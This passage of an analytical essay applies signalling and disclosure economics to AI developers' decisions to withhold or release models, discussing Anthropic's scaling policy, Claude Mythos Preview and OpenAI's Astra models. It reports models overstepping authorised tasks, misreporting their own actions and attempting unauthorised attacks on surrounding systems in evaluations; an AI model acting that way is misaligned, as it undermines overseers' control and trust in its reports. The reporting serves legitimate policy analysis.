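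Finally, a company can release a restricted version. This may be the right choice, since θ measures the harm from a particular release, and the same model can have a lower θ behind good safeguards. If a model has a θ of 0.60, restrictions that prevent 60% of the harm lower it to 0.24, which is below the social cutoff, but restrictions that prevent only 30% lower it to 0.42. Again, it is the developer who knows which figure is closer to the truth.

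### Why the rule must be open to change

A threshold that nobody could revise would sometimes be plainly wrong, because a company that writes one years in advance knows little about the models it will apply to. Anthropic decided in 2024 that its original threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help) was too low to justify the stronger safeguards attached to it. It also found that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Ziosi and colleagues, in the survey of open problems cited earlier, attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change.

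In the example, an outdated rule can still be better than letting the developer revise it freely. Suppose the developer has promised a cutoff of 0.30, and everyone then learns that users benefit more than expected, so each release is worth 50 to society instead of 30. The right cutoff is now 0.50. The average value of a cutoff c is 50c − 50c², which is 12.5 at the right cutoff and 10.5 if the developer must stick to 0.30. If the developer may revise the rule as it likes, it moves to the cutoff it prefers, 0.80, and the value is 8.

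If the benefit turns out to be 70, the outdated rule is worth 16.5 and free revision is worth 24. The two are equal at a benefit of 55. The need for revision is therefore a good argument against a rule that nobody can change, but a weaker argument for letting the developer change it alone. An outside body could approve changes, or changes could apply only to models whose training has not begun. At a minimum, a company should record each change and the reason for it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish change logs.

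### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge.

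Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on all developers. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy replaces the old pledge with promises to delay that depend on competitors. The promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, it will delay as needed to match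 their precautions. Anthropic does not promise to delay when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to release is greatest.

The argument has some merit, since withholding a model prevents less harm if people can get a similar one elsewhere. But this was also true in 2023, and Anthropic could have made its pledge conditional from the start. The model predicts that a developer whose B is too small will drop a pledge when keeping it looks likely to become burdensome. To Anthropic's credit, it changed the rule openly instead of quietly breaking it later, and it says it did so before the rule had put it at a disadvantage.

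Anthropic also clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The policy therefore permits a pause like the one in November 2026, but that pause is not evidence that any of the thresholds binds the company.

Outsiders can compare every version of the policy and read the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must say if it has redacted anything. One of Anthropic's promises to delay depends on whether it is in the lead, which outsiders can't check. An external review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are significant, although the trust may request one at other times. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and it has revised the definition twice since February. Under the July 2026 version, a dramatic boost to research from AI does not count as "dramatic acceleration" if other factors slow progress enough to keep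 the overall pace constant. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and says this has been hard to define. Still, each revision changes when the promises to delay and the duty to seek a review take effect.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity under its framework. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in part of the training of OpenAI's latest models, prompted by both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. On September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path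 to Astra* (2026) and declared in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

Whether a developer has to halt development can depend on who decides that a model has crossed a threshold. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. By the time it called Astra Critical, it considered its safeguards good enough, so on a literal reading the duty to halt never took effect. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but on August 18 it still described the update as a future task.

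OpenAI still took the process seriously. It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28, and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also gave the model a label that the company could have tried to avoid, though the label was easier to apply because it did not rule out release.

OpenAI published a good deal of evidence for its finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included the ExploitBench material, OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system starting from an ordinary user account.

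The public version comes with restrictions. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Further filters are meant to catch what gets past the model, but *Path to Astra* gives no failure rate for all the safeguards combined. That rate would be a better guide to the θ of the public release than the refusal rate is. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists another product for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, which the company announced on November 5.

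Outsiders can check parts of OpenAI's account. The maintainers of the affected software can confirm the two new flaws, and any customer can see what the product refuses to do, but customers can't repeat the browser attack without access to the unrestricted model. OpenAI also set traps to see whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date (roughly, the one most likely to act as its developers intend). But in the one outside result, Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be true because the tests differ, but OpenAI's alone would have given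 readers too favourable a picture.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She also said that the model was less prone to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more likely to press on without permission.

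OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model under its own rules, but the rule was not one of the published capability thresholds. Astra failed because of its behavior, which the High and Critical levels don't cover because they concern what a model can do. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The press reports give no figure for that bar or for the model's score, so outsiders cannot check how far the model fell short.

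The decision also doesn't show that OpenAI bound itself to act against its own interest, since a developer also withholds a model when release isn't profitable. Release had become less attractive for two reasons. First, after the Hugging Face break-in, another incident would probably have harmed OpenAI more than before. In the example, if the share of harm that the developer bears rises from 0.25 to 0.40, its own cutoff falls from 0.80 to 0.50 without any promise. Second, OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it gave up only the extra profit from an improved version.

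By November 18 OpenAI was saying that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI had also begun to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. If it releases the model later without publishing the earlier results, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standards.

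## What withholding or releasing a model tells outsiders

A developer that announces a finished model and then withholds it gives up revenue, which may lead investors to infer that the model is unusually capable and regulators to infer that the company is unusually careful. Both beliefs benefit the developer, so it might withhold a model even if it isn't dangerous.

### The cost of withholding

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In a version of his example, some job applicants produce work worth 2 to an employer and others produce work worth 1, and employers can't tell them apart. A year of education costs the abler applicants 0.5 and the others 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everybody else. A year and a half of education therefore raises pay by 1. It costs the abler applicants 0.75,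 so they get it, but it would cost the others 1.5, so they don't. Employers are then right to treat education as a sign of ability, even if nobody learned anything useful. An action can identify one type only if it costs that type less than the others and the reward lies between the two costs.

Withholding an AI model can work in the same way. Take a dangerous model with θ = 0.70 that would earn its developer 20, and an ordinary model with θ = 0.10 that would earn only 8 because it is less capable. As before, the developer bears a quarter of the harm, or 25θ. Withholding then costs the developer

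- 20 − 25 × 0.70 = 2.5 for the dangerous model,
- 8 − 25 × 0.10 = 5.5 for the ordinary one.

Outsiders see only whether the developer releases its model. If the developer withholds the model, outsiders reward it with a higher share price, more trust from regulators or easier recruitment.

| Reputational reward for withholding | Developer of the dangerous model | Developer of the ordinary model | Can outsiders tell the models apart? |
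|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | releases | releases | no |
| 4 | withholds | releases | yes |
| 7 | withholds | withholds | no |

Any reward between 2.5 and 5.5 separates the two. Below 2.5 both developers release, and above 5.5 both withhold.

The signal depends on the ordinary model being fairly profitable. If rivals sell similar models and it would earn only 4, a developer loses 1.5 by withholding it, compared with 2.5 for withholding the dangerous model. Any reward large enough to make developers withhold the dangerous model would then make them withhold the ordinary one too. A reward of 2 would make them withhold only the ordinary model, at least until outsiders noticed and stopped giving the reward.

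For the signal to work, the dangerous model's extra profit must be smaller than the extra harm that its developer bears. That extra harm is 25 × 0.60 = 15. The extra profit is 12 in the original case, so the signal works, but it is 16 when the ordinary model earns only 4, so the signal fails. If the developer bore less than a fifth of the harm instead of a quarter, the signal would fail in the original case too. Reputation can't replace liability here, because a developer that bears none of the harm always gives up more by withholding the more profitable model.

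A fixed reward is also unrealistic, because outsiders who suspect that many withheld models are ordinary will reward withholding less. Suppose half of all developers have a dangerous model and half have an ordinary one, and the reward is 8 multiplied by the probability that a withheld model is dangerous. If everyone withheld, the reward would be 4, too little to make withholding worthwhile for developers with ordinary models. If only dangerous models were withheld, the reward would be 8, and developers with ordinary models would withhold too. In equilibrium, 5 in 11 developers with ordinary models withhold, so about 69% of withheld models are dangerous and the reward is 5.5, which leaves those developers indifferent between withholding and releasing.

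Even this partly unreliable signal is useful. If users again benefit by 10, releasing the dangerous model brings society a net loss of 40, and releasing the ordinary one brings a net gain of 8. Leaving out the reward itself, the average value is −16 if everyone releases, 0 if everyone withholds, about 2.2 in the equilibrium where some developers of ordinary models also withhold, and 4 if only dangerous models are withheld. Regulators should therefore not worry too much that some companies withhold harmless models for the publicity, provided that dangerous models are reasonably common.

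### Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent real case began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

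Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving the model to defenders first. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven other launch partners received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It argued that similar capabilities would soon spread to less careful actors, so defenders should find and repair flaws before that happened. It also wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them first on a less dangerous model.

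These are good reasons, and they fit the problem of substitutes, since a head start helps defenders most when attackers will soon get something similar. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the risks credible and wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

No published threshold required Anthropic to withhold the model. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills and adds in a footnote that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. That policy has no threshold for cyber capabilities, so outsiders couldn't compare the model with a stated limit. They had to judge from the decision itself and whatever evidence they could get.

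An unexplained decision to withhold a model also does not tell outsiders what kind of danger it poses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urges policymakers to worry about what the model might do on its own initiative as well as about hackers. Anthropic had given some grounds for this concern. Although it called the model its best-aligned to date, it judged the risk from misalignment, while still very low, to be higher than for earlier models because rare misbehavior by a more capable model can do more damage.

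### What outsiders could confirm

A company with no new model would lose nothing by claiming to withhold one. Project Glasswing ruled out this kind of bluff, because dozens of organisations were using the withheld model and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. In the second, a model must attack a simulated company network that the institute built, called "The Last Ones". The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus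 4.6, the next best.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10.

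These tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was a large step forward, but they don't verify the thousands of flaws. Critics focused on that gap. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not published a comparison with existing security tools or a false-alarm rate. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf adds that withholding the model helps the company's image while making it harder for experts to check its claims. The same piece quotes Ajder, who defended Anthropic, saying he did not see the affair as "security theatre" and thought the claims were substantial.

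The missing false-alarm rate was a serious omission. Anthropic reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that this does not show how often the unfiltered model flags harmless code. Researchers have found that similar models that detect nearly every real flaw also report plausible flaws in code that has already been fixed. If Mythos Preview did this on a large scale, attackers and defenders would both need experts to sort through its results, and it would be less dangerous than the headline number implies.

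Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later compiled the public evidence and separated finding a flaw from writing code that exploits it, two skills that the launch announcement had not distinguished. On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the same trend. Some people had thought the two models equal, partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview.

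The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Newly recorded serious flaws among 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools, although the maintainers also thought it raised few false alarms.

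Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, dismissed the "Mythos drama" in April as "BS from self-delusion". Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports that he was replying to AISLE's claim. Epoch AI's review suggests that he was partly right about finding flaws but wrong about exploiting them. His error about exploitation matters more, since an attacker needs a working exploit.

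### Publicity, caution or scarce computers

A company can profit from the publicity of withholding a model and still have a dangerous model, but much of the argument over Anthropic's motives assumed that the company was either being careful or seeking attention. *Against credulous AI hype* sensibly argues that readers should treat the documents that accompany a new model as advertising to customers and investors. But the fact that Anthropic gained from its caution doesn't refute the claim that its model is dangerous. In the numerical example, the developer of the dangerous model withholds it only because of the reward, and outsiders are right to infer that it is dangerous. To refute the claim, a critic would also have to show that a company with an ordinary model would have found withholding it worthwhile.

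How much withholding the model tells outsiders depends on how much Anthropic gave up, which was less than it might seem. Anthropic used the model internally from February 24, and wrote in its risk report on the model that staff used it "heavily" for coding and generating data. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

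Selling a dangerous model only to trusted customers can benefit its developer more than general release, even without any publicity. Suppose these customers bring in 15% of the profit from general release and do no harm. The dangerous model then earns 3 under restricted access, more than the 2.5 its developer would gain from general release. The ordinary model earns only 1.2, compared with 5.5 from general release, so its developer would need a reputational reward of more than 4.3 to restrict it. Restricted access can therefore still be a good signal, and partners can contradict the developer if the model disappoints them, as the curl maintainers did. Restricted access also serves as a beta test, in which selected users find problems before the public does.

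A shortage of computing capacity is another possible reason for restricting access. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little by keeping an expensive model from most of them. The high price and heavy internal use are consistent with this, and the word "largely" in the system card allows for reasons other than cybersecurity. But the price may be high because the product is very good, and none of this shows that a capacity shortage was the deciding reason.

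If capacity was short, outsiders should have inferred less from Anthropic's decision. Suppose a shortage halves both the sales and the harm from general release. By withholding, the developer of the dangerous model now gives up only 1.25, and the developer of the ordinary one gives up 2.75. A reward of 4, which previously led only the first to withhold, now leads both to do so. A regulator interpreting such a decision would therefore want to know how much spare capacity the company had, which Anthropic also knows and outsiders mostly don't.

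### From withholding to two versions

On June 2, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and predicts that many other companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also says that general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

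One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everybody. Fable 5 passes risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic sold the same underlying model to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models.

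The timing is awkward for Anthropic. Read charitably, the June 2 announcement referred to safeguards that are both strong and precise, while Fable 5's were strong but crude. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model. A sceptic could answer that crude filters were presumably possible in April too. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how well the filters worked in each month.

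Anthropic ended up delaying release by about two months. If a model sells for a year and its profits and harm are spread evenly over that time, a developer that delays it by two months gives up a sixth as much as one that withholds it for good. That is a loss of about 0.42 for the developer of the dangerous model and 0.92 for the developer of the ordinary one. Any fixed reward above 0.92 would lead both to delay. A short delay is therefore a weak signal of danger, though it may give defenders valuable time.

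General release can reveal that a developer has exaggerated a model's abilities, because customers can test it themselves. Customers could test Fable 5 on ordinary programming, but its safeguards blocked the cyber skills that had led Anthropic to withhold its predecessor. Only partners with access to Mythos 5 could test those skills.

Anthropic has since released the next model of this class in the same two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and in October it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals. Outsiders now learn little from the restriction alone, because Anthropic restricts every model of this kind.

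### GPT-2

OpenAI had done something similar in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published a small version and held back the largest one until November, citing possible misuse. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, and people have teased OpenAI about withholding it ever since.

In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi defends OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold a model as reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what effect cheap text would have, and argues that Anthropic's fear was much more specific. This seems right. If a withheld model later proves harmless, that doesn't prove OpenAI was bluffing, because it may have honestly overestimated the danger. But the decision was weak evidence of danger even then, because OpenAI had no commercial product in early 2019 and gave up little revenue by waiting.

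### What rivals and attackers learn

The developer can't choose who draws conclusions from its decision. If withholding a model convinces regulators that it can break into hardened systems, rivals and attackers will probably believe it too. They learn that somebody has already built such a model, which may be the most useful thing to know before starting an expensive project to build their own.

Suppose a rival is considering spending 4 on a similar capability. Success would be worth 6, but the rival thinks there is only an even chance that current methods can attain it. The expected return is 3, so the rival doesn't start. A convincing announcement that the capability is attainable raises the expected return to nearly 6, which makes the project worth starting. The more reliable the announcement, the more it raises the expected return.

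Attackers may also learn where to look from an announcement that AI has found serious flaws in old, well-tested software. If AISLE is right that small open models can recognise some of the same flaws, attackers could start searching with the models they already have. Anthropic limited this risk by describing only flaws that the maintainers had repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, which keeps the details secret for now but lets the company prove later that it already knew them.

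It is hard to say how much the announcement sped up rivals, because AI companies were already improving quickly at cyber tasks. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 well under way before April, so Anthropic's announcement can't explain much of that model's progress. It may have had more influence on companies further behind.

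Anthropic could have repaired the flaws in secret, but secrecy would have been difficult with more than 50 organisations involved, and it would have given everyone else less reason to prepare. Announcing a capability is therefore easier to justify when rivals are close, since they would soon discover it anyway.

### Signalling good intentions

Outsiders may care less about one model than about whether its developer will behave well in future. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, discusses the many ways developers try to show this, from ethical principles to independent audits. The paper offers a framework rather than a new theorem, but it clearly explains why such signals lose their meaning.

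A signal works if it is hard to fake or burdensome for those who would fake it. A gazelle that can't run fast will struggle to imitate one that leaps high in front of a predator, but harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. Rosenstock draws on a 2018 model she built with Cailin O'Connor, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can apologise after cheating. Apologies that are burdensome or hard to fake can be trustworthy enough for cooperation to spread, provided the same players meet often and some are willing to accept apologies from the start.

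Rewarding a signal also changes what it means. Rosenstock applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The equilibrium in which 5 in 11 ordinary developers withhold their models is an example, since they withhold only because outsiders have begun to reward caution. Rosenstock also notes that companies can mislead without lying by publishing good results and leaving out related bad ones. The complaint about missing false-alarm rates is a specific case of this. One remedy is to use several different indicators, because a company finds it harder to manipulate all of them.

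Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could assure an adversary that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten that country's survival. In their game, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and state B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B waits, A gains an overwhelming advantage and can use it against B. Each side loses c if there is a war. An aggressive A would gain V from using its advantage, while a restrained A would gain nothing. B would rather fight than have A use its advantage against it.

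A signal can't separate the two types if sending it imposes the same loss on A whatever A does later. Suppose A would lose c = 5 from war and gain V = 10 from later aggression. An aggressive A that sends the signal avoids the war and later gains 10, so it will give up as much as 15 to send it. A restrained A only avoids the war, so it will give up at most 5. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive type from sending the signal therefore also deters the restrained type. This is the reverse of Spence's case, because here the type that B wants to screen out gains more from being believed.

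A penalty that applies only if A uses its advantage works better. If the penalty is at least V, here 10, neither type attacks, so B has no reason to start a war even though both types send the same signal and B can't tell whether A is aggressive. The two types can send different signals only if an aggressive A also loses something by leaving its advantage unused. That loss must be at least the cost of war, and the penalty must be at least V + c, or 15.

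Some of the game's logic applies to AI companies, although the game concerns states and companies don't choose between peace and preventive war. A developer that plans to release dangerous models may gain more than a careful one from keeping regulators away, so it may be just as willing to fund safety research for show. A penalty for releasing dangerous models would influence both kinds of developer without anyone having to tell them apart. But it is difficult to make the penalty large enough. Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI could make its owner so rich that sums which seem enormous today would no longer deter it. They also note that B may be unsure whether such an advantage is even possible, in which case a weaker assurance could be enough to prevent war.

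Their last result concerns intentions that change. Suppose a restrained state becomes aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage, and B would then lose L. B waits only if p ≤ c/L. With c = 5 and L = 50, B fights if the probability is above 10%, however sincere the original signal was. A company's intentions can also change, with a new chief executive or under pressure from shareholders, so its restraint over one model is limited evidence of what it will do with the next.

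## Publishing test results and the meaning of silence

A developer with good test results can prove that its model is safe by publishing them, without giving up any revenue. Outsiders can then draw conclusions about developers that publish nothing.

### Why silence should mean the worst

Let a model's safety be 1 − θ, where θ is its danger. Suppose five developers have models with safety levels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Each can prove its own figure at no cost and wants outsiders to think its model is as safe as possible. Outsiders know the five figures, but not which developer has which.

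If nobody publishes, outsiders expect 0.5 from every developer, so the developer at 0.9 gains by publishing. The other four then average 0.4, so the developer at 0.7 gains by publishing too. The remaining three average 0.3, so the developer at 0.5 publishes. The last two average 0.2, so the developer at 0.3 publishes as well. Only the developer at 0.1 stays silent, and outsiders know it is at 0.1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

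Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If a seller who cannot lie says a box contains "at least six" apples, a buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. If the seller gives no number, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. This is easy to believe when sellers compete, but Grossman shows that it also holds for a monopolist.

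The argument works only if somebody can check the claims. Grossman contrasts a seller who promises ten oranges in a box with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Anyone who has the test set and the model can check OpenAI's refusal rate for Astra, much as a buyer can count the oranges. OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date is closer to the doctor's claim.

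Outsiders must also be able to tell when a developer is holding something back. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a "persuasion game" in which a salesman or regulated firm may conceal any of its data but not falsify them. If reporting is free and the buyer or regulator can detect any omission, they assume that whatever is missing is very unfavourable, so the best response is to reveal everything. Outsiders can't detect omissions without a list of the tests that a developer ran. Suppose a developer runs four tests whose scores are random, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishes only the best. The published score will average 0.8, although the average test result is 0.5.

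When the conditions hold, a regulator can use evidence to get results that it could not get from bare claims. In the main example, a regulator that can check evidence and block releases can approve every developer that proves its danger level is below 0.30 and refuse everyone else, including those that stay silent. A developer at 0.50 cannot prove this. The average value to society is 4.5, the same as if the regulator saw θ directly, compared with zero for a ban.

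### When a developer may have no evidence

Some developers have no test results to publish. They may not have run a test, or the test may have been inconclusive. It is hard to prove that one has no results, so a developer with bad results can pretend to have none. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces this idea to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988).

Suppose safety is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer has evidence of it with probability q. A developer with evidence publishes if its safety is above some level t. The silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − q of all developers has no evidence and an average safety of ½, and a share qt is hiding evidence and has an average safety of t/2. Outsiders' estimate of a silent developer's safety is therefore

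[(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

A developer exactly at t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Solving for t gives

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

For q = 0.5 this is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

| Probability q that the developer has evidence | Developer publishes if safety is above | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding evidence |
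|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Unravelling starts as before but stops at t. When half of all developers have evidence, a developer whose evidence shows a safety level of 0.35 does better to stay silent, because outsiders will then estimate its level at 0.41. As evidence becomes more common, fewer developers stay silent, but a larger share of them are withholding bad results. Even when 99% of developers have evidence (q = 0.99), one silent developer in ten has none, and outsiders will judge it far too harshly.

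How much this ambiguity matters depends on what a regulator would do without evidence. In the main example, it would refuse an untested model because the expected harm is 50 and the benefit is only 30. It can therefore refuse all silent developers and lose nothing by failing to tell them apart. The value is then 4.5q, which is below 4.5 only because some developers cannot prove that their models are safe.

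The choice is harder if most models are fairly safe. Take again the case where danger levels are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, so that releasing every model is worth 5 on average. A regulator that requires proof of a danger level below 0.30 gets 9 on average from developers with evidence and nothing from the others, or 9q overall. Requiring proof is better than releasing everything only if q is above 5/9. If q is lower, the regulator should let silent developers release their models, even though it knows that some of them are hiding bad results.

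### The cost of proof

Publishing also has costs, including staff time, lost trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits. Verrecchia analysed such costs in 1983 in a model where everyone has evidence. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as a drop of c in outsiders' estimate of its safety. If developers below t stay silent, outsiders estimate their safety at t/2, while a developer at t gets t − c from publishing. These are equal when t = 2c, so with a cost of 0.10, developers below 0.20 stay silent even though everybody knows they have evidence. If only half of developers have evidence, the same cost raises the cutoff from 0.41 to 0.52.

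Publishing proof of an AI model's dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. The most convincing evidence that a model can break into a hardened operating system is a working attack, which anyone who reads it can try. Details of a biological test could also help someone plan an attack. Even good results can help attackers, since a full account of which tricks failed against a model's safeguards shows which ones are left to try. A published test may also end up in the next model's training data, as OpenAI feared with Astra.

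The loss from publishing is probably largest for the most dangerous models. Suppose it is 0.20θ, which still averages 0.10 over all models. If everyone has evidence, the cutoff rises from 0.20 to 0.29. The additional silent developers have a respectable reason for saying nothing, but outsiders can't tell whether it is their real one. A developer also bears only part of the harm if attackers use what it publishes, so it may publish too much when publishing an impressive attack would attract customers.

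One way to reduce the danger is to show the evidence to fewer people. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities to government bodies, to other developers that share their own information, and to independent experts. Details of training and planned uses would go only to governments. They want the government bodies to be able to keep such material from spreading, understand it and act on it, but admit that building these abilities would take time. They also concede that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a description of how a company makes its model safe may reveal a good deal about how it trains the model.

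Restricted reporting helps a regulator that decides on releases, but it helps the public less, because the public sees at most a summary. If a score is published without supporting evidence, readers must take it on trust unless someone they trust has checked it.

The cost of publishing does not always stop unravelling. Bertomeu and colleagues show that if disastrous values are common enough, outsiders think so badly of silent firms that even firms with bad news pay to publish it. This result may not carry over to AI, even though a few models could do enormous harm. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however dangerous outsiders think its model is, so the potential harm can exceed the penalty for silence.

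The same paper helps explain why companies sometimes publish bad news. Many of the managers' earnings forecasts in its data were worse than expected, which could not happen in a model where every firm has the same fixed cost of publishing. It can happen when costs differ between firms and outsiders can't see them. For some firms the cost may even be negative, because they would suffer more if the bad news came out later. OpenAI may have been in this position when it named Astra its first Critical model, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

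### What companies publish

Unravelling works quite well for AI models' capabilities but badly for their risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Twelve of the 13 tested their model's capabilities before release and published the results when they released it. Only four did the same for risks: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

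| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| List of the risks it considered | 9 |
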